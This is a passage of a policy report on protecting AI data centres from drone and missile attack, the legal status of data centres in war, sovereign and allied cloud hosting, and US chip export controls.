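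The private crews shot down almost 90 targets between starting work in spring and 16 November (Ukrinform's *Приватна ППО знищила вже майже 90 повітряних цілей* (2026)). Ukraine as a whole destroyed more than 8,000 drones and missiles in October alone. The private share is tiny, but a crew guarding one warehouse only has to stop what comes near it. A better measure would be how often defended sites survived an attack, but the ministry does not seem to publish that.

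The postal company Nova Poshta says its own air defence crews have shot down Shahed drones, according to *Postal service Nova Post says it has already shot down Russian Shahed* (Murdoch, 2026). But on 5 August, a Russian missile and drone attack destroyed its sorting centre in Kyiv. Ukraine failed to intercept the ballistic missiles that night, and Shevchenko says private air defence is no help against them. A turret and a few small drones would also do little to protect a data centre from cruise missiles like those Iran fired at Bahrain in July.

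In Russia, companies have had less choice about paying. They spent about 100 billion roubles (roughly $1.1 billion) on drone defence in 2024 and probably twice that in 2025, according to *In Russia, Private Companies Have Been Left to Pick Up the Tab* (Prokopenko, 2026). Much of the protection was improvised. At one refinery, steel cables stretched over a distillation column stopped a drone.

The government has since let companies pay for more powerful weapons. The Moscow Times' *Russia Lets Private Firms Buy Heavy Weapons* (2026) reports that they can now buy anti-aircraft guns, turrets, radars and jammers, which go directly to military units that guard industrial sites. Some large companies have agreed with the defence ministry to station Pantsir systems, which combine guns and missiles, near their plants. Euronews (2026) reports that parliament also passed a law allowing selected bank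 employees to jam and destroy drones at the banks' expense.

None of this has stopped the attacks. In May 2026, Ukrainian drones attacked eight of Russia's ten largest refineries, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Public's *The Kremlin has allowed large companies to fund the protection of their*. Refineries burn more easily than data centres, but both are large and hard to hide.

### Who should pay

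A radar or interceptor that protects a data centre also protects the factory next door, but neither owner counts the other's benefit when deciding what to buy. Suppose a system costs $4 million a year and would reduce expected annual losses by $3 million for the data centre and $1 million for each of five neighbours. Together they would save $8 million, twice the cost, but none of them would save enough to justify buying it alone.

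Companies could share the bill, as the Ukrainian MP Halyna Yanchenko suggests for those in the same industrial zone. SHERIFF tried to arrange this for several businesses, but they could not agree on how to split the cost. Some owners would not buy protection at any realistic price. Shevchenko says farming companies often compare the cost of protection with that of a new building and decide to "let it burn and rebuild it".

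The same problem can arise between a landlord and a tenant. If a landlord owns the shell of the example facility, a light strike costs the landlord up to $120 million in rent over six months, while the tenant loses up to $1.2 billion in sales. At a 1% yearly chance of attack, the landlord's expected loss of rent is up to $1.2 million a year. The landlord would not spend $4 million on air defence, even if it stopped every drone, unless the tenant helped to pay.

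However, companies can also buy too much of the kind of air defence that protects their own sites only by moving the damage elsewhere, which leaves the country no better off. A jammed drone may fall on someone else, and an attacker who sees a turret at one site may choose an undefended site nearby. This is a good reason for the military to approve equipment and control its use, as in Ukraine.

The case for public air defence is that protecting people and property from foreign attack is a basic job of the state, which companies already fund through their taxes. Prokopenko calls the costs that Russia has shifted to companies an unregistered tax on revenue, and the finance ministry has refused to make them tax-deductible. Companies may also lack control over the defences they pay for. Russia's main business lobby complained to President Putin that the military kept reassigning the reservists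 who guarded industrial sites.

Public air defence is harder to justify for a data centre than for a town, because the data centre's owner could have built elsewhere. A Patriot battery stationed to protect only the example facility would be a subsidy of $143 million a year, almost a quarter of the site's yearly capital cost. If the state had no spare batteries, it would have to take one from somewhere else, perhaps a city, whose residents would bear the risk while the data centre's owner gained most of the benefit.

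A government could reduce this problem by charging large sites for dedicated cover while letting the military decide where to send scarce missiles. It could reasonably warn sites of attacks for free, since telling one more site about an approaching drone takes nothing away from anyone else.

### Defending data centres like air bases

Several American proposals would treat the largest data centres as defence assets. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* proposes that the government designate "National Compute Nodes", clusters that the economy and the armed forces depend on. These would get priority for transformers, power and fibre, as well as physical defences comparable to those of strategic ports and air bases.

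In *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, Balents (2026) similarly argues that the logical next step is to apply the approach of Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system, to AI data centres. The Pentagon had not done so by August. Northern Virginia alone has more than 300 data centres close to the Pentagon and CIA headquarters, so air-defence batteries there could protect both the data centres and the government sites.

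Experts at a House hearing in April asked for more federal action, but the Trump administration had not signalled that it wanted new security requirements for data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). A Pentagon committee studying threats to AI infrastructure is due to report to Congress in January 2027.

The alternative to shooting down weapons is to persuade an enemy not to launch them. Experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as their top security priority. A threat costs much less than a missile battery and can cover every site at once. But it works only if the enemy believes it and can avoid the punishment by not attacking.

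That second condition was missing in the Gulf, because the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran. On 5 March, they reportedly struck at least two data centres in Tehran in response to the attacks on Amazon. The digital-rights group SMEX cites reports linking one of them to the Revolutionary Guard. Iran nevertheless kept attacking Amazon's sites in Bahrain. Nobody knows what Iran would have done without those strikes, but the episode is poor evidence that retaliation protects data centres during a war. A threat of retaliation is more likely to work in peacetime, when a government such as China's or Russia's would have more to lose by starting a war.

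### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

Some owners worry that military protection would give an enemy a legal reason to attack. The test is in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. An object is a lawful target, or "military objective", only if it meets both of these conditions:

1. By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
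2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it, wholly or partly, would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the test binds them as customary law, as Just Security explains in its analysis of the strikes. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that the object is civilian. Even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain.

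| Data centre | Effective contribution? | Definite military advantage? | Probable status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian customers, guards and fences | No | No | Civilian |
| Civilian customers, interceptors nearby | The interceptors may contribute, but the building does not | From destroying the interceptors | Interceptors may be a target; building remains civilian |
| Running military targeting or intelligence software | Yes, while in use | Usually | Military objective |

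Guards who keep out thieves do not contribute to a war. Neither does the site's importance, since words such as "critical" and "essential" have no effect under the test, as Just Security notes in a separate article on civilian infrastructure. Designating a site as a National Compute Node would therefore not make it a lawful target. But an enemy would learn from the designation that the armed forces depend on the site, which would make it harder to claim that the site's status was in doubt.

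An interceptor turret that belongs to a country's air-defence network and fires on military orders very probably meets both conditions, so an enemy may lawfully attack it. The data centre beside it does not become a military target just because it is defended. But if the turret is on the roof, the enemy may be able to argue that damage to the building was an acceptable side effect, so the owner should put the turret some distance away.

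Nuclear power stations have a legal exception for defensive weapons that data centres lack. States must avoid placing military objectives at or near the stations as far as possible, according to ICRC's *Dangerous forces* (2022), but Article 56 of the protocol allows weapons that serve only to defend a station. It also protects those weapons from attack as long as their crews use them only for that purpose.

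The crew also take a legal risk, because civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *In the Line of Fire*, list the Red Cross's three criteria for direct participation: the act is likely to cause military harm, causes it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Ivan Bondarchuk, a Ukrainian lawyer, told Business Censor that civilian operators who help to detect and destroy targets could lose their protection. An operator who fires only at a drone attacking a civilian building has a better argument for keeping it, because defending people against unlawful violence does not normally count as direct participation. That argument is weaker for a crew that shoots at whatever the air command tells it to.

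Ukraine's rules also do not settle who is responsible if a private crew hits the wrong target, or whether an operator may refuse an order to fire. The company is liable for damage its employees cause at work, and the rules provide no special insurance for crew members who are killed or injured.

Running military software affects a data centre's legal status much more than installing a turret does. A building contributes to military action if it processes intelligence, supports operational planning or runs targeting systems, but not if it only stores staff records for civilian government employees. According to Just Security, a company's contract with a military is not enough to make a building a target, because the test applies to the particular building and what it is doing or will do. Training a model that an army later uses does not make the building a target permanently. But Ioannis Kalpouzos,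 a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept (2026) that a building could be a target while it is being used to train models for military operations.

A site can become a military objective even if only a small share of its work is military. During the Second World War, the Allies repeatedly attacked a Norwegian plant that mainly made hydrogen for fertiliser but also produced heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. The Asser Institute's *Attacks against prohibited targets* describes the plant as without doubt a military objective. On the prevailing view, the whole of a data centre becomes a target if it has one important military customer.

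Lawyers disagree about how much the other customers then count. The United States and Israel hold that an attacker need not weigh damage to the civilian parts of a single building that is a military objective, while the Red Cross holds that the attacker must. Inconvenience is not harm under either view, so the outage of banking apps in Dubai would not by itself make an attack excessive. The loss of hospital systems could, if patients suffered as a result.

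### Were the Gulf strikes lawful?

Iranian state television said that the aim of the March attacks, including the one in Bahrain, was to identify the data centres' role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". That reason does not meet the legal test for a target, because an attacker has to establish a building's military role before striking it. Iran also claimed that the American military had used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. If that was true, and Iran had good evidence of it at the time, the sites could have been lawful targets. Iran described the July attack as retaliation for the bombing of a nuclear plant, a reason unrelated to what the computers were being used for.

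No public evidence supports Iran's claim of military use. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) concludes that the strikes were probably war crimes. In Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026), the researcher Vincent Boulanin says the infrastructure was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Just Security says public information does not allow a definitive judgement, but it doubts that the US military kept its most sensitive work in these data centres. US military rules require contractors to store data in the United States or on American bases unless an official authorises an exception.

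Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the United States turned the Gulf's data centres into military sites by using them to support its operations. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud and which American forces reportedly used to help identify targets in Iran. This may well explain why Iran saw Amazon as an enemy, but it does not show that any military work ran in the buildings Iran hit, since Amazon has data centres in dozens of countries.

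### The cost of keeping military customers separate

The safest legal course is to keep military work out of civilian buildings. Moffet and Travers argue that states have a duty to do this, just as they have a duty not to put a munitions factory in a residential area. This separation is already common for the most sensitive work. Microsoft reserves two American cloud regions for the Pentagon, served by data centres in Iowa and Virginia, and South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre. Amazon sells the Pentagon portable data centres that can operate on their own.

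Ordinary military use of commercial software is harder to separate from civilian use. Hickey and colleagues, who are lawyers at Mayer Brown, note that a military customer may buy the same service as everyone else and share the same machines, with only software separating their data. Access controls can keep other customers from reading military files, but they can't protect those customers' data from a missile strike on the shared machines. Often the company can separate military and civilian use only at the level of individual users. If it labelled military work, it would at least know where that work runs and could keep it away from hospital records or payment systems.

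Companies prefer to share sites because it is cheaper, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a military customer needs 5 MW on average and 10 MW at busy times. In the example facility, it can borrow the extra capacity from other customers, so its share of the site costs about $150 million. A separate site must be big enough for the busiest times, which costs $300 million, plus up to $20 million for its own fences and gatehouses. The difference is up to $170 million, or up to about $33 million a year at the example facility's average capital rate.

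The owner would break even if moving that customer out reduced the yearly chance of a light strike on the main site by 2.7 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible in the Gulf only if the enemy knows the customer has moved and cares. Hickey and colleagues advise companies to publicise that their sites are civilian and how much harm an attack would do, since an attacker has to take that harm into account.

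Iran may ignore the separation of military and civilian work, since it drew up its target lists without considering which buildings did military work. Vogt and Kollars (2026) point out in *Data Center Warfare* that one attack on a data centre harms every organisation that relies on it. Separation protects civilian customers from a lawful strike, but an owner within range of Iran would still need air defence against an unlawful one.

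## Sovereign and allied hosting

A government can lose access to a computing service even if nobody attacks the data centre. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using two of its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a way to bypass one model's safeguards, and argued that the flaw was too narrow to justify the order.

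The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export control powers of its kind. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). For about two and a half weeks, a European ministry that relied on either model could not use it, even if the servers were in Europe.

Governments use sovereign hosting to keep legal or operational control over the data and computing they depend on. With allied hosting, they place computing in a friendly state under an agreement between governments and accept some dependence on that state.

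### Five ways to host a government's computing

Data residency requires data to stay in a given country or, under European Union rules, somewhere in the Union, but a foreign company may run the servers.

A sovereign cloud run by a foreign company adds barriers between the local service and the parent. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. According to the cloud consultancy Cloudvisor, a separate German legal entity runs it, all its operators live in the EU, and it has its own billing and login systems. Amazon still owns the German entity.

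In a nationally owned data centre, the state or a domestic company owns and runs the site, so there is no foreign parent company that could be ordered to close it. The chips and much of the software usually still come from abroad.

A data embassy holds a state's data on foreign soil but under the state's own law. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement. The servers are in a Luxembourg government data centre, and Luxembourg's police may not enter Estonia's space or seize anything in it without Estonia's consent. Estonia, which borders Russia, keeps copies of essential registers there so it could still prove who owns what land if it lost the data centres at home. It moved these copies abroad in peacetime, whereas Ukraine had to move its data in a hurry in 2022.

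Allied hosting sites are usually much larger than data embassies and, unlike them, remain under the host country's law unless the governments agree otherwise. One example is the Abu Dhabi campus, which grew out of an agreement between the United States and the UAE.

The table compares these arrangements with keeping the data on a foreign company's ordinary cloud abroad. Government orders in the table include orders from both the operator's home state and the host state.

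| Arrangement | Physical attack | Theft and spying | Government orders | Chip supply | Local politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data residency | Worse if all copies must stay in one small country | Little change | Removes the foreign host, but not the operator's home state | No change | Worse, since someone has to build at home |
| Foreign-run sovereign cloud | As for residency | Lower, with local staff and separate systems | Lower, but the parent can still receive orders | No change | As for residency |
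| Nationally owned site | As for residency | Depends on the operator's skill | Much lower | May be worse for a small buyer | As for residency |
| Data embassy | Much lower, with a copy far from the danger | One more site to guard | Low, if the host keeps its word | No change | Lower, since the site is small |
| Allied hosting | Depends on the ally | Worse, with the host's staff and spies nearby | Worse, since the host gains power over the site | Often better, if the agreement includes chips | Lower at home |

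EU rules treat the Union as one territory, so an Estonian ministry could keep a copy of its data in Spain and still comply. This partly avoids the danger of keeping every copy within range of the same missiles.

### American servers in a European capital

If a European ministry stores its files and runs an AI assistant on an American company's servers, the CLOUD Act of 2018 allows an American court to order the company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored outside the United States. The service keeps running while the company copies the data, and if the court also orders secrecy, the ministry may never find out. The company can challenge the order, but if EU law forbids it to comply, it has to choose which law to break. In 2025, a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach the American authorities without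 French consent, though he said it had never happened.

Encryption helps if only the ministry holds the keys, because the company can then hand over only scrambled files. But an AI assistant has to read a document before it can summarise it, so the servers must unscramble the text to do this. Some newer chips can hide data from the operator during processing, which reduces the risk of exposure but does not eliminate it.

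Under a sanctions order, the company has to stop serving the ministry, and encryption cannot prevent that. In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press later reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court itself. European governments have this power too. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the service days later, after Nayara went to court.

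The host government could send police to stop anyone from switching off the servers, but an ordinary cloud region depends on login systems, licences and updates that the parent company controls from abroad. A sovereign cloud should last longer if the parent cuts it off. Amazon says it designed its European one to keep running even if it loses contact with the rest of the company. Someone would still have to fix new security flaws, so a ministry could rely on it while moving to another service, but not permanently.

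A missile strike makes the legal arrangements irrelevant, because the attacker decides whether the service stops. An American cloud company can keep a copy abroad more easily than a small national operator can, but its nationality could also make it a target, as it did in the Gulf.

A chip embargo would gradually reduce the service's capacity. If the operator normally replaces a quarter of its chips each year and retires the old ones on schedule, it would have 75% of its original capacity after one year and 50% after two. It could keep old chips longer, but they would fail more often and fall further behind new ones.

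| Event | Who can stop the service on the American company's servers? | What changes if a national company owns the servers? |
|---|---|---|
| US court order for data | Nobody needs to, since the company only copies data | The court has no direct hold on an operator without American business |
| US sanctions order | The company, on Washington's orders | The servers keep running, but American suppliers may end support |
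| Missile strike | The attacker | The operator may have fewer places to move the work |
| Chip embargo | Nobody at once, but capacity shrinks | Nothing, if the chips are American |

The order to Anthropic differed from all four because it applied to the model. A nationally owned data centre would have helped only if the ministry had run a model whose weights it held itself, such as one that anyone can download.

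### Who operates the world's data centres?

Local data centres with foreign operators are common. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) identified 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth a total of $360 billion. They asked an AI search tool the same question about each of 193 countries, searched by hand where it found nothing clear, and checked every entry themselves. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there. They used investment as a rough substitute for computing capacity, which few projects publish. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

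| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues conclude that building data centres locally does not guarantee sovereignty if foreign companies run them. Their conclusion rests partly on a state's legal right to regulate its own companies abroad. The problem could arise often, because even if domestic companies ran every AI project whose operator is unknown, they would have 44% of projects by value and American companies 56%.

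The exact figures are less reliable. The search question included the phrase "partnerships with large companies", which may have turned up more projects involving well-known American companies. Richardson and colleagues' 53% figure for the foreign-operated share wrongly includes Chinese companies' data centres inside China. Public information on Chinese projects is also scarce.

They estimate that Washington could claim some authority over 80% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. They start with the 54% of all data-centre capacity that stands on American soil and add the American-operated share of the rest:

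0.54 + 0.46 × 0.56 = 0.80

Epoch AI's newer figures put 72% of AI computing in the United States and 10% in China. With these figures, the result is 82% if American companies operate nothing in China (0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56). However, a legal claim does not guarantee control, because the company may resist and the host country may forbid it to obey.

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) suggest measuring a country's AI sovereignty as the sovereign share of the computing power it uses. That share depends heavily on what counts as sovereign. If location is enough, every project in the dataset is sovereign. If the operator must be domestic, between 19% and 44% of AI investment outside the United States and China qualifies. If the chips must also be domestic, probably almost none qualifies, since Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project that disclosed its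 GPUs.

### Europe's four levels

The European Commission's draft *Cloud and AI Development Act* of 3 June 2026 would require governments to choose between these meanings for each task. Three foreign companies hold more than 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Under the draft, member states would assess how much harm losing a public service or its data could cause, then buy cloud services at the matching level out of four. The workload shares below are the Commission's working assumptions, as reported by the legal site Mondaq, and the level 3 figure is the remainder after subtracting the other levels.

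| Level | Main requirement | Share of public workloads | Could an American company qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | About 70% | Yes |
| 2 | Operating staff in the EU too, with safeguards against foreign access and sanctions | About 20% | Perhaps, by separating its European business |
| 3 | European ownership and control, or a provider from a recognised country | About 9% | Not alone, but possibly in a joint venture |
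| 4 | No foreign control, including over software components | About 1% | No |

S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, works in partnership with Google and is an existing example of the kind of joint venture that might reach level 3.

At level 1, the ministry in the example could stay with the American company but would remain exposed to the court order and the sanctions order. Level 2 is harder to interpret, because an American-owned provider must guarantee that foreign authorities cannot access the data, while the CLOUD Act requires its parent company to hand over whatever data it controls. The provider could meet both requirements only if the parent had no means of accessing the data.

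Critics object to the draft for opposite reasons. In *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, Peters (2026) gives the view of a trade association whose members include large American technology companies. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) and Zuzanna Warso, of the think tank Open Future, expect the draft to preserve the status quo. Level 2 still allows American cloud companies, and the assessment covers dependence on foreign software but not hardware.

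The Commission's numbers better support Irion's case about the overall market. American companies acting alone would lose access to about a tenth of public workloads, and private customers could still buy what they liked. The trade association has a fair point about that tenth, because ownership rules would exclude a company however good its security was. Irion's point about hardware matters most for AI, because a level 4 service could run entirely on American chips and gradually fail under an embargo.

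European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the draft as in progress on 18 November, and Mondaq does not expect adoption before 2027.

### OpenAI's offer to governments

Companies also sell sovereign hosting directly to governments. OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. Under this programme, it offers to help governments build data centres on their own soil and adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services. In return, it asks partner countries to invest in Stargate, its data-centre project. Stargate UAE was the first site under the programme.

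OpenAI's German plan shows how many companies one such service can depend on. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service for German public employees. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud would run it in Germany, using Microsoft's cloud technology and OpenAI's models. German control of the operator would make it harder to copy the data secretly, but Washington could still order Microsoft to stop updates or OpenAI to withdraw its models. An order to OpenAI is a real danger, because Sobhan reports that in June Washington asked the company to limit its newest model to vetted partners.

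### What sovereignty costs

Sovereign services from large companies usually cost 10–30% more than their ordinary ones. The consultancy BCG puts the premium at 10–20% for Google's sovereign cloud and 15–30% for Oracle's European one. Amazon's isolated cloud for the American government costs 20–30% extra.

tecRacer's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026) compares six services in Brandenburg and Frankfurt and finds a premium of about 15% for each. A terabyte of storage, for example, costs $288 instead of $251. Circlo, however, found the sovereign cloud slightly cheaper for three services. The likely explanation is the currency. The sovereign cloud's prices are in euros, and tecRacer's unconverted figure for the terabyte is €248, which looks cheaper than $251 to anyone who overlooks the exchange rate. The 15% premium is therefore the better estimate.

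If customers rented the example facility's full capacity, a 15% premium would cost them up to $360 million a year. That is more than twice the April price of full war insurance for the building, and it would not pay for any drone interceptors. The comparison is rough because tecRacer priced storage, databases and ordinary computing rather than AI chips.

Customers also get fewer services for their money. Cloudvisor counts about 90 in the sovereign cloud, against more than 240 in Amazon's ordinary European regions. Futurum Group's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Debuts with Independent EU Infrastructure* notes that this is more than a new Amazon region normally offers, so the gap may shrink. The small number of sites is a more serious weakness. The sovereign cloud opened with two availability zones, both in one region, and in March Iran disabled two zones in the UAE on the same day.

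A government that builds its own AI data centre faces a different calculation, because most of the cost is fixed:

cost per chip-hour used = yearly cost / (chips × 8,760 hours × share of time in use)

The example facility costs about $640 million a year in capital and electricity for 38,000 chips, or $1.92 per chip-hour if the chips are never idle. At a rental price of $10, owning is cheaper if the chips are busy more than 19% of the time. If the price fell to $3, they would have to be busy more than 64% of the time. These figures leave out software and staff, but they suggest that a government with steady demand need not pay much extra to own its chips, though a small country with occasional needs would.

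Governments can regain some of the lost scale by sharing capacity. Suppose ten governments each use 5 MW on average and 10 MW at busy times. Ten separate sites would need 100 MW and cost $3 billion at the example facility's price. If the busy times seldom coincided and 60 MW was enough for all ten, sharing could save $1.2 billion. The Commission's draft would create a "EuroCloud Federation" through which public bodies could share spare capacity. Each government would then depend on the others to release capacity in a crisis, when all of them might need it.

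Subsidies add to the public cost. The EU has promised to support up to five AI "Gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. At the example facility's price per chip, each would cost about $8 billion and all five nearly $40 billion. By June 2026, more than a year after the announcement, nobody had started building one, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They think governments should focus on faster permits and grid connections, because AI data centres that open on time are profitable without public money. Their argument is convincing for commercial sites, but a site reserved for sensitive state work may never attract enough customers to cover its costs.

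Governments that restrict themselves to sovereign providers may also have to wait for computing capacity. Raconteur warns that European researchers need GPUs now and that certified local providers may not have clusters to match those of the large cloud companies. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or similar setbacks for 12% of the local projects in their dataset, and for 36% of those in Russia.

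### Should frontier AI be hosted by allies?

The choice of location matters more for frontier systems, the most capable AI models of their time, because they are valuable to thieves and hard to replace. Three Washington research organisations accept that some American AI computing will be hosted abroad but disagree about how much and where.

*Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, proposes keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, particularly Australia and the United Kingdom. Other partners would get less powerful computing. The paper supports large data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia if security measures protect them and the Gulf states cannot overtake the United States. It also recommends that Washington offer partners useful AI applications, so that fewer feel they need their own frontier computing.

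Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for Carnegie after the March strikes, are warier of the Gulf. They cite its governments' ties to China and interest in surveillance, and the danger of attack. They also doubt that the region has enough electricity. The Gulf generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. The planned Abu Dhabi campus would use about 4% of the Gulf's total at 71% utilisation, so the electricity objection applies to a much larger build-out. They propose a loose coalition of democracies that would coordinate investment and security rules and give its members better access to chips.

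Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines which work could go to which country and on what conditions. It lists four dangers: theft or sabotage, the host country's legal powers, long-term dependence on that country, and physical attack. The August paper only sets out the questions, and Brookings plans to publish a framework for answering them over the following nine months. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google has a commercial interest in the answers.

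Carnegie and Brookings differ most on dependence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tell potential hosts that even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing could give them influence if they could credibly take it offline, much as oil gives OPEC influence. Brookings regards the same influence as a danger to the United States. Carnegie proposes spreading the sites across countries. If 20% of a company's computing is in one foreign country, that government can threaten all of that 20%, but if ten countries share it equally, each can threaten only 2%. This works unless the hosts act together, as OPEC's members try to.

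Allies have the opposite worry, that they will depend on Washington. The order to Anthropic applied to citizens of friendly countries as much as to anyone else. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call doubts about American reliability understandable but say that allies cannot do without American technology for now. They add that a host can bargain more easily with a company that has already invested there. That bargaining power would have been little use in June, because Washington made the decision and Anthropic opposed it. CNAS recommends technology that protects partners' privacy, which would help against spying but would not prevent access from being cut off.

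A promise from the supplier's government would be a better answer. The Commission's draft contains a version of this. It would let providers from a recognised country qualify for level 3 only if that country could not force them to degrade or interrupt their services, had EU approval of its data protection, and had a cloud market open to European companies. The United States would probably fail the first test after June. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, with which the Commission discussed its plans, look like stronger candidates, though none has cloud companies as large as the American ones.

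Other critics fear that chips or model weights will leak from partner countries to China. CNAS replies that strict safeguards can limit the leaks, and that partners who cannot get American computing power may turn to Chinese suppliers. The argument about Chinese suppliers is weak for now. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the AI chips China produces in 2026 to provide only 1–2% as much computing power as those the United States produces, and Richardson and colleagues found almost no AI investment abroad with a Chinese operator. China has little to offer a country that wants a site the size of Abu Dhabi's, though that could change within the working life of a data centre built today.

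Keeping training at home also doesn't fully protect a model, because a company that answers users' requests from a foreign data centre has to load the model's weights onto machines there, where a thief can steal them. The company could serve only older models from riskier countries, which would limit the loss but give local customers a worse service. A company following Brookings' approach of matching work to places would have to weigh that trade-off for each model.

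Training does not have to be near users, so an American company could look for power, money and speed in Canada or Finland before considering an exposed country. Local inference and government records are harder to place elsewhere. For these, the host and the company can agree on who may enter the building, who holds the keys and how much notice each must give before cutting off the service. Brookings points out that no such agreement can guarantee the site's physical safety.

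## Export controls and the freedom to move chips

A company may need the US government's permission to move its own machines to a safer country, even if it has power and a building ready there. American export controls apply to a chip for its whole working life, so they limit where a company can move its chips as well as where it can buy them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. They apply to Nvidia's chips even though factories in Taiwan make most of them, because those factories use American technology.

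### Chips, countries and owners

BIS classifies chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 1,980 by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Each chip in the example facility's 72-chip racks would have a TPP of about 40,000. Data-centre chips fall into the strictest class at a TPP of 4,800, or lower if they pack a lot of computing into a small area. The rules also cover servers that contain such chips, so they apply to nearly every machine in a new AI data centre.

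An export takes a chip from the United States to another country. A re-export takes it from one foreign country to another, such as from the UAE to Finland. A transfer within a country changes who uses the chip or what it is used for. An owner who moves racks from Abu Dhabi to Ajman and keeps using them for the same purpose normally has not made a transfer. The UAE could therefore spread its campus around the country without asking BIS about each move, unless an earlier licence ties the chips to one building.

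These definitions can decide whether a sale is possible. Since January 2026, BIS has considered some applications to send chips to China case by case, if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. But the easier review applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse re-exports of the same chips to China, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). An owner in Abu Dhabi therefore could not count on selling its old H200s to a Chinese buyer.

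The main rule now in force is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It works with older rules that sort countries into groups. Group D:5 contains countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Group D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman. Group A:5 contains close partners such as Finland, Canada and India.

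| What BIS looks at | When advanced chips need a licence, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Destination | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except countries also in A:5 or A:6 |
| | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American and the sender files reports |
| | The UAE, unless BIS has approved the recipient |
| Headquarters | Any destination, if the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in a D:5 country or Macau |
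| Use | Any destination, if the data centre will supply a lot of computing to companies based in a D:5 country or Macau |

Headquarters can therefore matter as much as location. Microsoft can send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company needs one, and a Chinese company needs one almost anywhere. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it treats a subsidiary according to its ultimate parent, according to Holland & Knight (2026). BIS also keeps lists of restricted companies. A rule extending those restrictions to the companies' affiliates is suspended until 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The rule could take effect during a long contract signed now, so a data centre owner should check who owns its partner before signing.

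### Renting chips from abroad

Until November, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could legally rent one in another country. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

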